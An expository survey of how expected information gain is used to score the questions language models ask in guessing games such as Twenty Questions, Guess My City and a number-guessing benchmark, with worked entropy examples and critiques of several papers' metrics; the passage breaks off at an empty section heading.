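# Measuring whether language models choose informative questions under uncertainty

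## What makes a question informative and how the gain is calculated

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. People use these models as assistants, and their requests often leave out something the assistant needs, such as the budget for a trip, the medicine a patient already takes, or which of two files to change. The model can guess the missing detail or ask for it. Some questions remove far more uncertainty than others, so an assistant may ask many questions and still get little information.

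Researchers measure how well models ask questions by giving them tasks that require finding a missing fact. The tasks include guessing games, the board game Battleship, logic and medical problems with a fact missing, the discovery of hidden rules, and interviews about a person's tastes. The *asker* chooses the questions. The *answerer*, which may be a program, another model or a person, knows the hidden answer and replies. The simplest score is how often the asker ends up right, but an asker can guess correctly after bad questions or make a mistake at the end after good ones. Many experiments therefore score the questions themselves, usually by *expected information gain* (EIG), which measures what a question is worth before it is answered.

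### Candidates, beliefs and entropy

Suppose the answerer has picked one of 16 animals and the asker has the list. Each animal that the evidence has not yet ruled out is a *candidate* (many papers say "hypothesis"). The asker's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the candidates. At the start, the asker has no reason to favour any animal, so each gets a probability of 1/16.

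*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty a belief contains, in bits:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. When all the candidates are equally likely the formula shrinks to the base-2 logarithm of their number, so the 16 animals come to 4 bits: it takes four halvings to get from 16 to 1. A lopsided belief has less entropy than an even one over the same list. If one animal has probability 0.85 and the other fifteen have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 1.20 bits, although every animal is still in the running. It reaches zero when a single candidate holds all the probability.

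Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an answer by multiplying each candidate's old probability by the probability of hearing that answer if the candidate were the true one, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 8 of the 16 animals are mammals and the answerer never errs. A "yes" to "Is it a mammal?" multiplies each mammal's probability by 1 and every other animal's by 0. After rescaling, the eight mammals have a probability of 1/8 each, and the entropy is 3 bits.

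If the answerer gets one reply in ten wrong, the same "yes" multiplies each mammal's probability by 0.9 and each other animal's by 0.1. After rescaling, each mammal has a probability of 0.1125 and each other animal has a probability of 0.0125. No animal is ruled out, and the entropy falls to 3.47 bits instead of 3.

### Expected information gain in two forms

The asker has to choose its question before it hears the reply, so it can only average over the replies it might get. EIG is the average fall in entropy:

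$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{target}) - \text{average of } H(\text{target after the answer})$$

The average weights each possible answer by how likely the asker thinks it is. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced a measure of this kind for scientific experiments, building on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley later developed it into a broader theory of experimental design, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. Statisticians now use the term Bayesian experimental design for choosing each question or experiment by its EIG under a probability model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method and lists uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering.

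A second formula always gives the same number by looking at the answer instead of the target:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer once the target is known})$$

This version is often easier to work with, because a yes-or-no answer has two possible values while the target may have thousands. It also shows that a good question has an answer the asker can't predict but someone who knew the target could predict well.

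The table works through five questions about the 16 animals with the second formula.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy of the answer once the animal is known | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the animals 8 to 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Splits them 4 to 12 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Names a single animal | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Splits them 8 to 8, answer wrong 10% of the time | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
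| Answered at random whatever the animal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first formula gives the same gains. For the 4-to-12 split, a "yes" (probability 1/4) leaves 4 animals, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and a "no" (probability 3/4) leaves 12 animals, or 3.58 bits. The average is 3.19 bits, down from 4 at the start, so the gain is 0.81 bits. For the even question with the unreliable answerer, either reply leaves 3.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

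If one reply in ten is wrong, the asker loses almost half the information because they cannot tell which replies are wrong. A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit, and a *redundant question*, one whose answer already follows from what the asker knows, has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero.

The bottom row of the table matters in practice because an asker that looks for unpredictable answers will learn nothing from many of them. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for selecting questions with a language model's own probabilities, gives an example with made-up numbers. The asker is trying to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, and 0.17 bits remain once the asker knows who the man is, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal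 has nearly as high an answer entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain even once the asker knows who he is, so the EIG is 0.01 bits.

Both formulas need a model of the answerer that gives the probability of each answer for each candidate. With a list of candidates and a few possible answers, the calculation is a short sum. Free-text answers are much harder because there are too many possible replies to go through. A program has to sample some replies and then estimate the overall probability of each, which takes another round of sampling. Rainforth and colleagues describe this nested estimate as a long-standing obstacle to using the method, and they also describe newer techniques that reduce the computation.

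They also point out that EIG depends on the asker's model. If that model fits the world badly, bad questions will get high scores, and more computing won't fix this. Two researchers who build different models of the same conversation can give the same question different scores.

### Expected gain, realised gain and the share of what remains

*Realised information gain* is the fall in entropy after the reply the asker actually receives, so it depends partly on luck. Naming one of the 16 animals has a 1-in-16 chance of removing all 4 bits and a 15-in-16 chance of removing 0.09 bits. An asker that guesses right on its first turn gets four times the realised gain of one that splits the list in half, even though the expected gain of its question was only about a third as large.

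Realised gain can also be negative. Under the lopsided belief, with one animal at 0.85 and fifteen at 0.01, asking about the favourite has an EIG of 0.61 bits. If the reply is "no", fifteen equally likely animals remain, and the asker's entropy rises from 1.20 bits to 3.91. The realised gain is −2.71 bits, even though the asker has learned something important, namely that it was overconfident. EIG itself is never negative. Expected gain is the fairer measure of how well a model chooses, and realised gain becomes usable when an experiment averages it over many games.

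EIG is hard to compare between turns of a game because there is less uncertainty left to remove late in the game. If two animals remain, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy of the belief is 0.47 bits. A question that settles which animal it is therefore gains only 0.47 bits, while an even split on the first turn gains 1 bit. Dividing EIG by the entropy of the current belief corrects for this. The result, *normalised EIG*, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. In this example, it is 1.0 for the question that settles the answer and 0.25 for the even split on the first turn.

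The correction can make scores rise even when the questions are not getting better. An asker that starts with 16 animals and halves the remaining set exactly on each of four turns scores 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00. Normalised scores are therefore safest for comparing askers that have the same amount of uncertainty left. Comparing each question with the best one available on that turn would avoid this problem, but it requires working out which question was best.

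### Narrowing a class or testing a guess

In 1966, the psychologists Mosher and Hornsby used a rougher version of this measure. They watched 90 boys, aged about six, eight and eleven, play a version of Twenty Questions with 42 pictures. They distinguished *constraint-seeking* questions, which cover several pictures at once ("Is it a toy?"), from *hypothesis-scanning* questions, which test one ("Is it the hammer?"). Bartley's *Experimental Studies of 9-15 Year Old Children's Use of Categorisation* (1982) reports that only 5 of the 30 six-year-olds asked any constraint-seeking questions, compared with 26 of the eight-year-olds and all of the eleven-year-olds. The three groups needed on average 26, 15 and 11 questions to find the picture, whereas halving the remaining pictures with each question would take five or six.

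EIG explains most of the contrast between asking about one picture and asking about a class of pictures. With 42 equally likely pictures, a question about one of them gains 0.16 bits, and a question about half of them gains 1 bit. EIG also explains a third kind of question, which Mosher and Hornsby named pseudoconstraints. "Does it have a sail?" sounds like a question about a class, but only one picture had a sail, so it gains exactly as much as "Is it the sailboat?"

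The number of questions needed to reach the solution, by contrast, depends partly on luck. In a second game with a limit of ten questions, 11 of the 30 six-year-olds succeeded, almost as many as the 12 eight-year-olds who did. Mosher and Hornsby suspected that the hidden picture, a doll, was a popular guess.

Bartley doubted that the wording of a question shows how efficient a child is. In three experiments with 108 children aged 9 to 15, the older children asked more questions about categories but did not need significantly fewer questions to finish. A question about a category can be inefficient if the category is badly chosen or overlaps with what earlier answers ruled out. The same caution applies to any study that grades a model's questions by their style.

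Testing a single guess can also be a good choice. With two equally likely candidates left, naming one gains a full bit. In *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015) gave children and young adults ten possible reasons why a man was late for work. When the reasons were equally common, even the worst constraint-seeking question, a split of 2 to 8, had an EIG of 0.72 bits. When some reasons were much more common than others, asking directly about one with a 1-in-4 chance gained 0.81 bits and could end the game immediately. Every age group, from seven-year-olds up, asked more constraint-seeking questions when the reasons were equally common.

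For a direct guess among ten equally likely reasons, Ruggeri and Lombrozo report an expected gain of 0.15, but the correct figure is 0.47 bits. Their number matches the realised gain after a "no", which ignores the one-in-ten chance that the guess is right. The error does not affect their argument, since 0.47 is still below 0.72, but it shows how easy it is to confuse expected and realised gain.

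### Why the best next question may not give the shortest game

An asker that picks the question with the highest EIG on every turn follows a *greedy* rule. This rule ignores how each question changes the expected gains of later ones. Rainforth and colleagues note that the expected gains of the single turns add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence, which seems a good reason to make each gain large. But because the gains depend on each other, picking the largest on each turn may not give the largest total.

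A small case makes the loss visible. Lay pictures of the 16 animals on a table and allow the asker two of three questions:

- "Does it swim?" (true of 6 animals)
- "Does it lay eggs?" (true of 6 animals, 2 of which also swim)
- "Is it in the left half of the table?" (true of 8, among them 5 of the swimmers and 5 of the egg-layers)

The greedy asker starts with the question about the table because it splits the animals evenly and gains 1 bit, while either of the other two would gain 0.95. The answer already provides much of the information the other two questions would have provided, so whichever comes next adds only 0.75 bits, for a total of 1.75. Asking about swimming and then about eggs gains 1.91 bits in total.

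Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* proves upper and lower bounds on how much worse a greedy asker can do than the best possible strategy in games with a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and reliable answers. The greedy asker always picks the question that divides the remaining probability most evenly, which under these conditions is the question with the highest EIG. If all N candidates are equally likely, it needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy, where ln is the natural logarithm.

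In outline, the proof starts from the fact that if the best strategy needs Q questions on average, some available question must remove about 1/Q of the probability. The greedy choice removes at least that much, so repeating it until one candidate is left takes about Q × ln N turns. The full proof is more involved because a strategy with a short average can still be slow for particular candidates.

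The guarantee is useless for small games. With 16 animals, it allows the greedy asker up to 11 times the optimum, or about 44 questions, while naming the animals one by one takes at most 15. It becomes useful for large sets. With a million candidates, the limit is about 55 times the optimum. If the optimum is near 20 questions, the limit is about 1,100, a tiny fraction of the nearly one million questions that naming candidates one by one could take.

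Dasgupta also showed that the guarantee cannot be made much tighter, by constructing games in which the greedy rule falls behind by nearly that factor. The greedy rule can do even worse when the candidates have unequal probabilities. For any n of at least 2, there is a game with 2n + 1 candidates in which the best strategy needs fewer than 3 questions on average and the greedy rule needs at least n/2. In such a game with 201 candidates, the greedy rule needs at least 50 questions on average.

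These games were designed to make the rule perform badly, but Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018), in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, also found in examples and simulations that measures looking one step ahead are not optimal over a sequence of tests. The rule does badly in these games because the available questions are restricted. If an asker can put any yes-or-no question to a reliable answerer, it can identify one of 16 equally likely animals by halving the set four times, and no strategy needs fewer questions on average. A language model free to word its own questions is probably closer to this case than to Dasgupta's constructions, as long as it can generate questions that split the possibilities as needed. Planning ahead can still help. Rainforth and colleagues report that programs trained in advance to choose whole sequences of experiments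 have beaten greedy selection in tests, partly because they take later steps into account.

### When information is worth nothing

EIG weights every bit of information equally. Lindley intended it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An assistant usually asks because it is about to act, and the relevant quantity is then the *value of information*, which is how much an answer is expected to improve a later decision, minus any loss from asking. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares several ways decision analysts have measured the benefit: the expected gain in money, the expected rise in utility, or the highest price a person should pay to learn the answer before choosing.

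In the earlier example of 16 animals, suppose a zookeeper has to put the unidentified animal in a heated or an unheated house, and 12 of the 16 need heat. The right house scores 1 point and the wrong one scores 0. Without asking a question, the keeper chooses the heated house and expects 0.75 points.

"Is it nocturnal?" splits the animals 8 to 8, so it gains one bit about which animal it is. Whatever the reply, 6 of the 8 remaining animals need heat, so the keeper still chooses the heated house and expects a score of 0.75. The answer is worth nothing, and the keeper should not ask if asking has any downside, such as interrupting a busy user. "Does it need heat?" splits the animals 12 to 4 and gains only 0.81 bits, but it raises the expected score to 1, so it is worth 0.25 points before subtracting any penalty for asking.

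The target of the measurement can be almost anything the asker wants to know, so the keeper could measure information about the need for heat instead of the animal's identity. This helps, but information gain can still differ from the value of the answer. Suppose seven of the eight nocturnal animals need heat, and five of the other eight do. Asking whether the animal is nocturnal now provides 0.06 bits about the need for heat. But the heated house remains the better choice after either reply, so the value of the answer is still zero.

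## Guessing a city or a number from a known set of possibilities

When a game has a fixed list of possible answers, a program can count how many remain possible after each reply, which makes entropy and information gain easy to calculate. Researchers began testing language models on such games in 2023. Those models are now out of date, but some of their failures recur in later experiments.

### Twenty Questions with early models

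In *ChatGPT’s Information Seeking Strategy*, Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, a list of 8 or 16 things and told it to find the hidden one in as few yes-or-no questions as possible. They built the lists so that good questions existed. For example, half the things might be mammals and half birds, with another property dividing each half evenly. A second copy of the model answered the questions.

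With eight candidates, an asker that halves the list until two remain and then names one needs 3.5 questions on average. GPT-3.5-turbo took 7.24, which is more than the average of four or five needed to name the candidates one at a time.

The model's questions looked competent in style, since 74% of them covered a class of things instead of naming one. Its first question also gained nearly as much information as the best possible one. Its later questions gained less on average than naming a single candidate would have, and 39% of its second questions had an EIG of zero. In 57% of games, it kept asking questions after the replies had left only one possible answer. It did better, at 6.4 questions, when the prompt told it to write out the remaining candidates before each question, so part of its difficulty was keeping track of them.

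These figures are approximate. Bertolazzi and colleagues again used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge which things each question applied to, and it got 83% right in a check of 180 judgements. They also kept only the successful games.

*Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2024) made the game harder by giving the asker no list of possibilities. The asker had 20 turns to identify a common thing or a celebrity. GPT-4 found 31% of the things and 50% of the celebrities. Zhang and colleagues describe this as far better than human players. GPT-3.5-turbo found 28% and 27%, Claude 2 found 21% and 31%, and Vicuna 7B, a small open model, found 9% and 6%. The weaker models started going through specific options too early, repeated questions in different words, or made guesses that contradicted earlier replies.

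A success rate depends on both the questions and the final guess. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replayed the last turn of each game with a different model. They scored games by success, with a small deduction for length. On common things, GPT-4 scored 0.26 and Vicuna 7B scored 0.07. The score was only 0.10 when Vicuna 7B made the last guess after GPT-4's questions, and 0.08 when GPT-4 made the last guess after Vicuna's questions. GPT-4's advantage therefore depended on both its questions and its final guesses.

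### Guess My City

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the gain of every question in a game about the world's 40 most populous cities. One model asked the questions, a second answered "yes" or "no", and a third struck out the cities that each answer excluded. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, filled the second and third roles in every game. Each row of the table below covers 120 games, three for each target city. A game stopped after 30 turns if the asker had not named the city.

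In half of the comparisons, the asker saw the current list at every turn, and in the rest it saw only the conversation so far. Only some models wrote out their reasoning before each question.

| Asker | List | Written reasoning | Games won | Turns | Gain per turn (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | shown | yes | 100% | 7.12 | 0.78 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | shown | no | 100% | 7.95 | 0.70 | 5.32 |
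| Qwen3-8B | shown | yes | 100% | 8.86 | 0.65 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | shown | no | 77% | 16.02 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | shown | no | 100% | 9.33 | 0.64 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on word games | shown | no | 100% | 9.57 | 0.63 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | hidden | yes | 93% | 14.88 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | hidden | no | 10% | 29.13 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | hidden | yes | 94% | 15.82 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
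| Qwen3-8B | hidden | no | 8% | 29.60 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | hidden | no | 81% | 18.65 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on word games | hidden | no | 78% | 17.18 | 0.40 | 5.14 |

These turn counts can be compared with those of an ideal asker. Forty equally likely cities have 5.32 bits of entropy. Because 40 is not a power of two, the best strategy identifies 24 of the cities after five answers and the other 16 after six, an average of 5.4 answers.

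The game, however, ends only when the asker names the city. This doesn't always take an extra turn, because the last question can itself be a guess. If two cities remain and the asker guesses one, a "yes" ends the game and a "no" means one more turn. The best plan under this rule takes 5.8 turns on average, of which naming adds 0.4. An asker that waits until it is certain before naming a city uses a full extra turn and averages 6.4.

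The best result in the table, 7.12 turns for Qwen3-30B Thinking with the list shown, is therefore about 1.3 turns above the ideal. With the list hidden, no model averaged fewer than 14 turns.

Qwen3-8B offers the cleanest test of the effect of reasoning, because the same model can run with or without written reasoning. With the list hidden, reasoning raised its win rate from 8% to 94%. With the list shown, reasoning raised the win rate from 77% to 100% and nearly halved the number of turns. The gap between the two Qwen3-30B models is very large with the list hidden and less than one turn with it shown, but they are separate releases with different training, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning.

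Llama 3.1 8B wrote no reasoning but won 81% of its games with the list hidden, so a lack of reasoning cannot fully explain why two Qwen models won only 8% and 10%.

It is also unclear why showing the list helps so much. The list tells the asker which cities are possible, but it also saves the asker from tracking which ones have been ruled out, because the third model removes cities from it after each reply. Showing the 40 names only once, at the start, would separate these two effects.

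### Why gain per turn mostly repeats the length of the game

Pedrozo and colleagues present gain per turn as their main measure of how good the questions are. They calculate it from realised gain. Every won game starts with 40 cities and ends with one, so its total is always 5.32 bits, whether the asker split the list skilfully or named cities at random until one was right. Dividing a constant by the number of turns gives the length of the game in another form. For Qwen3-30B Thinking with the list shown, 5.32 bits over 7.12 turns comes to 0.75 bits, close to the reported 0.78. (Averaging the ratio game by game, instead of dividing the averages, would explain the small difference.)

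Expected information gain (EIG) would avoid this problem because it gives no credit for a lucky guess. Calculating EIG requires the list of cities before each question and a model that can judge which cities a question applies to, and the experiment already has both.

### Nearly all the information and very few wins

Qwen3-8B, with no reasoning and the list hidden, had the strangest result in the table. It gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits but won only 8% of its games.

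If Qwen3-8B gained the full 5.32 bits in the games it won, it gained an average of about 4.92 bits in the games it lost, leaving 0.40 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty is zero when one city remains on the list and at least one bit when two or more remain, so an average of 0.40 is possible only if at least 60% of the lost games ended with a single city on the list. In most of its losses, Qwen3-8B had therefore received enough replies to identify the city among the 40 but did not name it within 30 turns.

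One likely reason is that the asker did not know what was on the list. The prompt tells it to find a secret city, but not that only the 40 largest qualify. Suppose Paris is the only French city among them. Learning that the city is in France reduces the list to one name and the measured entropy to zero, but the asker still has to consider Lyon and Marseille. The reported gain is the reduction in uncertainty for someone who has the list, and the asker may still be much more uncertain.

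The prompt may have made things worse. It includes an instruction to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, although naming the target is the only way to win. A model that took this literally would keep asking questions without naming the target. A third possibility is that Qwen3-8B, which updates the list, removed cities it should have kept, making the list shrink faster than the replies justified.

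These obstacles can all be overcome, since Llama 3.1 8B won 81% of its games under the same rules and Qwen3-8B with reasoning won 94%. But the reasoning version still had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its average total gain was the full 5.32 bits even though it lost 6% of its games, so those games too must have ended with one city on the list.

For Qwen3-8B with the list hidden, reasoning added 86 percentage points to the win rate but only 0.37 bits to the total information gain, so much of the benefit came from recognising the answer and naming it. Reasoning may also have made the search faster. Gain per turn cannot measure this because it includes the turns after only one city remained, but counting the turns needed to reach that point would.

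In the games Qwen3-30B Instruct lost, by contrast, its questions did not narrow the possibilities enough. Those games ended with about 1.7 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to roughly three cities.

### Questions the models considered and rejected

A model's written reasoning also shows which questions it considered before choosing one. Pedrozo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these questions from the reasoning of the two Qwen models, then calculated how much information each question would have gained.

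With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and chose the best of them 19% of the time, while Qwen3-30B Thinking considered 7.6 and chose the best 25% of the time. Both models considered fewer questions with the list shown. Qwen3-8B considered 5.1 and chose the best 36% of the time, while Qwen3-30B Thinking considered 5.9 and chose the best 26% of the time. Both models did better than chance, since picking at random would have found the best question very roughly 10% to 20% of the time.

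Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that the smaller model makes up for its limits by exploring more widely, while the larger one comes up with better questions. The figures support this only weakly because "best" again means the largest realised gain. With the list shown, the best question considered by Qwen3-30B Thinking gained 1.40 bits on average, above the 1-bit limit on the *expected* gain of a yes-or-no question. The comparison therefore favours questions that would have been lucky, which the asker can't identify in advance.

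The distortion can be large. Suppose an asker considers five questions about the 40 cities. One splits them 20 to 20, and the other four each pick out a different group of 10. The even split has the highest EIG, so it is the right choice. But if the target is in one of the groups of 10, asking about that group would have gained 2 bits instead of 1. If membership in each group is independent of membership in the others, the target has a 32% chance of being in none of them. An asker that always chose correctly would therefore score 32% on this measure, about the same as the two Qwen models scored when shown the list.

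### Guessing a four-digit number

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents AR-Bench, a benchmark with three tasks, one of which requires deduction but no general knowledge. The asker has 25 rounds to find a four-digit number with no repeated digits, which allows 5,040 candidates, or 12.3 bits. In each round it guesses a number, and a program replies with how many digits are in the right place and how many belong to the number but are in the wrong place. If the hidden number is 4071 and the guess is 4193, the reply is one digit in the right place (the 4) and one in the wrong place (the 1).

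There are 14 possible replies, so a guess can yield much more information than a yes-or-no question. Any first guess has an EIG of 2.77 bits. At that rate, five guesses would provide the 12.3 bits, so the limit of 25 rounds is generous.

Most models found few or none of the 100 test numbers. GPT-4o found 35%, Llama 3.1 405B 12%, Llama 3.1 70B 8%, GPT-4o-mini 6% and Qwen2.5-7B 4%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B found none. Undergraduates in a small trial succeeded every time.

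QwQ-32B, a *reasoning model* (one trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it responds), found 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the benefit of reasoning in Guess My City, especially since QwQ-32B did better than GPT-4o on AR-Bench's detective task. Something specific to this game, such as the guess format, may have lowered its score, but the scores alone don't show whether it did.

Many errors came from misusing the feedback. In its failed games, GPT-4o misunderstood the feedback 61% of the time and did not work out where a correct digit belonged 55% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 78% and 81%. Increasing the limit from 25 rounds to 100 raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate only from 8% to 18%.

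Zhou and colleagues also let other models read Llama 3.1 70B's finished games and make the final guess. The success rate stayed at 7% or 8% with every model, including GPT-4o. Either Llama's guesses had not gathered enough information or none of the models could combine the replies. Counting how many of the 5,040 possible numbers fit all the replies in each game would show which explanation is right.

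### Slower progress in later rounds

Zhou and colleagues used a second score to track progress during the game. In the number task, each digit in the right place adds 25% and each correct digit in the wrong place adds 12.5%. A random guess averages 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0% at round 5 and 28.6% at round 25, barely better than random guessing. GPT-4o rose from 40.6% at round 5 to 55.9% at round 10, then more slowly to 70.1% at round 25.

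Zhou and colleagues report that, across AR-Bench, models gained an average of 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5 points between rounds 20 and 25. They suggest that models become less effective as the conversation gets longer. However, in the number task, Llama 3.1 405B gained more in the later interval (5.6 points) than in the earlier one (4.8 points).

The score is also a poor guide to what the asker has learned, because it measures how close the guess is to the answer. Suppose the first guess contains no correct digit. It scores zero, but the reply rules out four digits and leaves 360 candidates, a gain of 3.8 bits. If one digit is correct but in the wrong place, the guess scores 12.5% and leaves 1,440 candidates, a gain of 1.8 bits. A good player may also choose a guess that cannot be right in order to test several digits at once, and the score penalises this. When progress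 on the score slows, the guesses may therefore still be informative.

The other two tasks let the asker word its own questions. In the detective task, the asker questions five suspects and names the murderer. GPT-4o was right in 54% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 62%, compared with 80% for the human players and 20% for a random choice. In the situation puzzles, the asker uses yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, such as how a family could receive a letter from a man buried months earlier. GPT-4o scored 63 and the human players 67, but the score compares the text characters in the asker's explanation with those in the correct one. *BALAR* (2026) points out that the correct explanation's characters in random order could earn a perfect score.

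### Newer models in smaller games

More recent models have scored far higher on a version of the number game. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* that o3-mini found the number in 95% of games, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 91% and Qwen2.5-7B in 21%. All three models are older than those in use in December 2026.

This version is much easier than the original. The numbers have three or four digits drawn from only four or five symbols, which allows between 24 and 120 candidates. The researchers also fix the first guess and give the model the reply to it. They used nine combinations of number length, symbols and first reply, each of which leaves between 2 and 9 candidates. In one combination, for example, the reply is that three of the four digits are in the right place and the fourth is not in the number. With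 five symbols, the one unused symbol must replace one of the four digits, so four candidates remain.

o3-mini therefore faces at most 3.2 bits of uncertainty when it makes its first choice, compared with 12.3 bits in AR-Bench, so its 95% cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 35% as evidence of progress. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more informative, because the model failed in four games out of five with at most nine numbers left to consider.

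*TurnBench-MS* (2025) uses a code of three digits from 1 to 5, which gives 125 possible codes. In each round the model proposes a code and consults up to three checkers. Each checker tests the code against a hidden rule, so the model must work out the rules as well as the code. The human players solved every game. The models tested included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and success fell as low as 17.8% in the harder of the two modes.

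*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a Word Guess task that is closer in size to Guess My City. The asker knows that the hidden word is one of 40 five-letter words, and each guess brings feedback on which letters are correct and where they belong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.8 turns and GPT-4o 12.9. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper reports 2.4 turns in its results table but 5.37 in its text. Feedback on five letters can exclude far more words than a "yes" or "no", so the city game's ideal of 5.8 turns does not apply here, and a good asker needs fewer. GPT-4o's result is weak, though better than the 20.5 turns it would take on average to try the words in random order and ignore the feedback.

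## Scoring open-ended questions when there is no list of candidates

A program could score every question in Guess My City because it had the names of all 40 cities. If the target can be any everyday object and the asker can ask anything, no such list exists, so a program can't calculate EIG the same way. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, note that calculating EIG takes more work when there are more candidates, possible answers or questions to compare. There may be infinitely many questions in ordinary language.

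Allowing only yes-or-no questions would make scoring easier but would exclude the most informative questions. A question can gain at most the base-2 logarithm of its number of possible answers, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. If the 16 animals from the earlier example come from four continents, four from each, "Which continent does it come from?" gains 2 bits. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a matching limit for whole games in *Re-Search*, where 20 yes-or-no answers can supply at most 20 bits about the target.

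Keh, Chiu and Fried (2023), in *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval*, compared yes-or-no questions with open questions in a game that did have a list of candidates. Their program had to find one photograph among 100 similar ones, and it picked each question by EIG. With yes-or-no questions, it took 13.4 turns on average and was right 73% of the time. With open questions, which GPT-4 wrote from captions, it took 3.8 turns and was right 83% of the time.

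However, open questions introduced a new kind of error. "What is the dog eating?" assumes there is a dog, and the model that predicted the answers would confidently name a food even when the photograph had no dog. Reaching 83% required checking questions for false assumptions and letting the answerer decline to answer. Without these safeguards, open questions took 9.6 turns and were no more accurate than yes-or-no questions.

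### GuessingGame

Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *GuessingGame*, removed the list. The asker has 50 turns to name a physical object, and each setting of the experiment covers the same 858 objects, one game each. The answerer knows the object and replies in free text. A third model, the checker, rejects "What is the object?" and any question that breaks the rules of the setting. It also sorts the questions into five types:

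- *attribute* (what colour, shape, size or material it has)
- *function* (what people use it for)
- *location* (where people keep or find it)
- *category* (whether it is, say, a musical instrument)
- *direct guess* (whether it is a table)

The checker's output matched human labels on 95% of 1,000 questions. The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B for all three roles, except in settings that required another model. All the models in the experiment are much less capable than those in use in December 2026.

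### Measuring how far an answer shifts a belief

The first of the two scores that Hutson and colleagues propose tracks a belief about properties, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", instead of objects. It starts with no properties at all and changes after each answer:

1. An interpreter, a Gemini model, reads the question and answer and names up to five properties. It gives each a relevance between −1 and 1. A score of −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic".
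2. A program multiplies the weight of each named property by $e^r$, where $r$ is its relevance. A property that is new to the belief enters with weight $e^r$.
3. The program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and drops properties with too little weight.
4. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new belief has moved from the old one:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_c b_{\text{new}}(c)\,\log_2\frac{b_{\text{new}}(c)}{b_{\text{old}}(c)}$$

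In their example, the asker asks "What material is it made of?" and the answerer replies that it is shiny and metallic. The interpreter gives metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6. The example has no starting belief, so we can assume that five properties had equal weight before the answer.

| Property | Before | Relevance | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.30 |
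| Steel | 0.20 | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| Aluminium | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| Plastic | 0.20 | not named | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Wood | 0.20 | not named | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Before any properties are dropped, the shift is 0.09 bits, which is very small for an answer that would lead most people to rule out wood and plastic. Wood and plastic lose weight only because the others gain it.

*Information Theory and Statistics* (Commenges, 2015) shows that this kind of shift, averaged over the possible answers, equals the expected fall in entropy. The result applies to beliefs over possibilities when exactly one of them is true. Here, more than one can be true. A steel pan is both metal and steel, but the two properties have to split the same probability. The score therefore can't be read as bits of uncertainty about the object.

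New properties cause a bigger problem. Their old probability is zero, and the formula would divide by it, so Hutson and colleagues replace the zero with one trillionth. Suppose the belief had contained only plastic and wood, at 0.5 each. By the printed formula, the same answer about a shiny metallic object would now score 32 bits instead of 0.09. The score would depend mostly on how much probability the interpreter assigns to properties it had not named before.

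### Removing objects from a knowledge graph

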